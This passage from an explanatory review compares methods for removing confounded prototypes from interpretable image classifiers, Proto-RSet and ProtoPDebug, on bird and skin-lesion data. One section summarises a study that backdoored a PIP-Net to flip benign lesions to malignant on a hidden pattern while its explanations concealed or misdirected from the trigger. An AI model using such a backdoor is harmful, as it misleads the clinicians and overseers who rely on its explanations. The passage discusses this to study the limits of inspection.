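Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and far more predictable. Ordinary retraining of the last layer preserved accuracy equally well, but it could give the removed prototypes new weights. Only ProtoPDebug raised average accuracy, and the gain was much smaller than the variation between its runs. Proto-RSet can only choose among features the network has already learned, so it can't add those the network failed to learn because the squares made them unnecessary.

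After one participant's feedback, 7 of Proto-RSet's prototypes (0.5%) still showed squares, compared with 21 of ProtoPDebug's (6.3%). The relative gap is smaller in counts than in percentages because the ProtoPDebug model had far fewer prototypes in total. Proto-RSet guarantees that marked prototypes stay removed, so the participant had not marked any of its seven prototypes that still showed squares.

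A second test used skin lesions. Ten of the network's 21 prototypes were duplicates or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of these raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned that the tenth was necessary, and removing it anyway lowered accuracy to 57.9%. The paper presents the warning as an advantage because it prevents an unexpected loss of accuracy. The warning could equally indicate a problem with the model, which relied on a prototype that seemed to show something other than the lesion. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model relied on a confounder or the display marked the wrong part of the image.

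### Faults that people don't see

All these methods depend on what the display shows. Baniecki and Biecek showed how much the display can hide, using a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions with 85% accuracy. They trained it to change its prediction from benign to malignant when an image contained a particular pattern. In a simple version of this attack, one prototype highlighted the pattern, so a person could have found and removed it. In a second version, the prediction changed but the explanation stayed the same. In a third, the explanation also changed, but to prototypes that drew attention away from the pattern.

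Such an attack requires control over training, but ordinary confounders can also be hidden, as the traces of JPEG compression were. A person using ProtoPDebug would probably approve a box on the bird even if the match depended on compression, and the remembering term would then strengthen that match.

A network corrected for one visible confounder can also start using another. In Bontempelli and colleagues' experiment with the five bird species, the networks initially had prototypes for branches and sky. Most of these disappeared after the first correction, but one species acquired a prototype for the sea. In the experiment with coloured squares, the corrected network sometimes used water, which nobody had forbidden. The forgetting term penalises only what people have marked, so if a crest and a stretch of sea predict the class equally well, the term does not favour the crest until somebody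 marks the sea. Correction for the five species stopped when participants found no background in any prototype's strongest match, but weaker matches could still have been on background.
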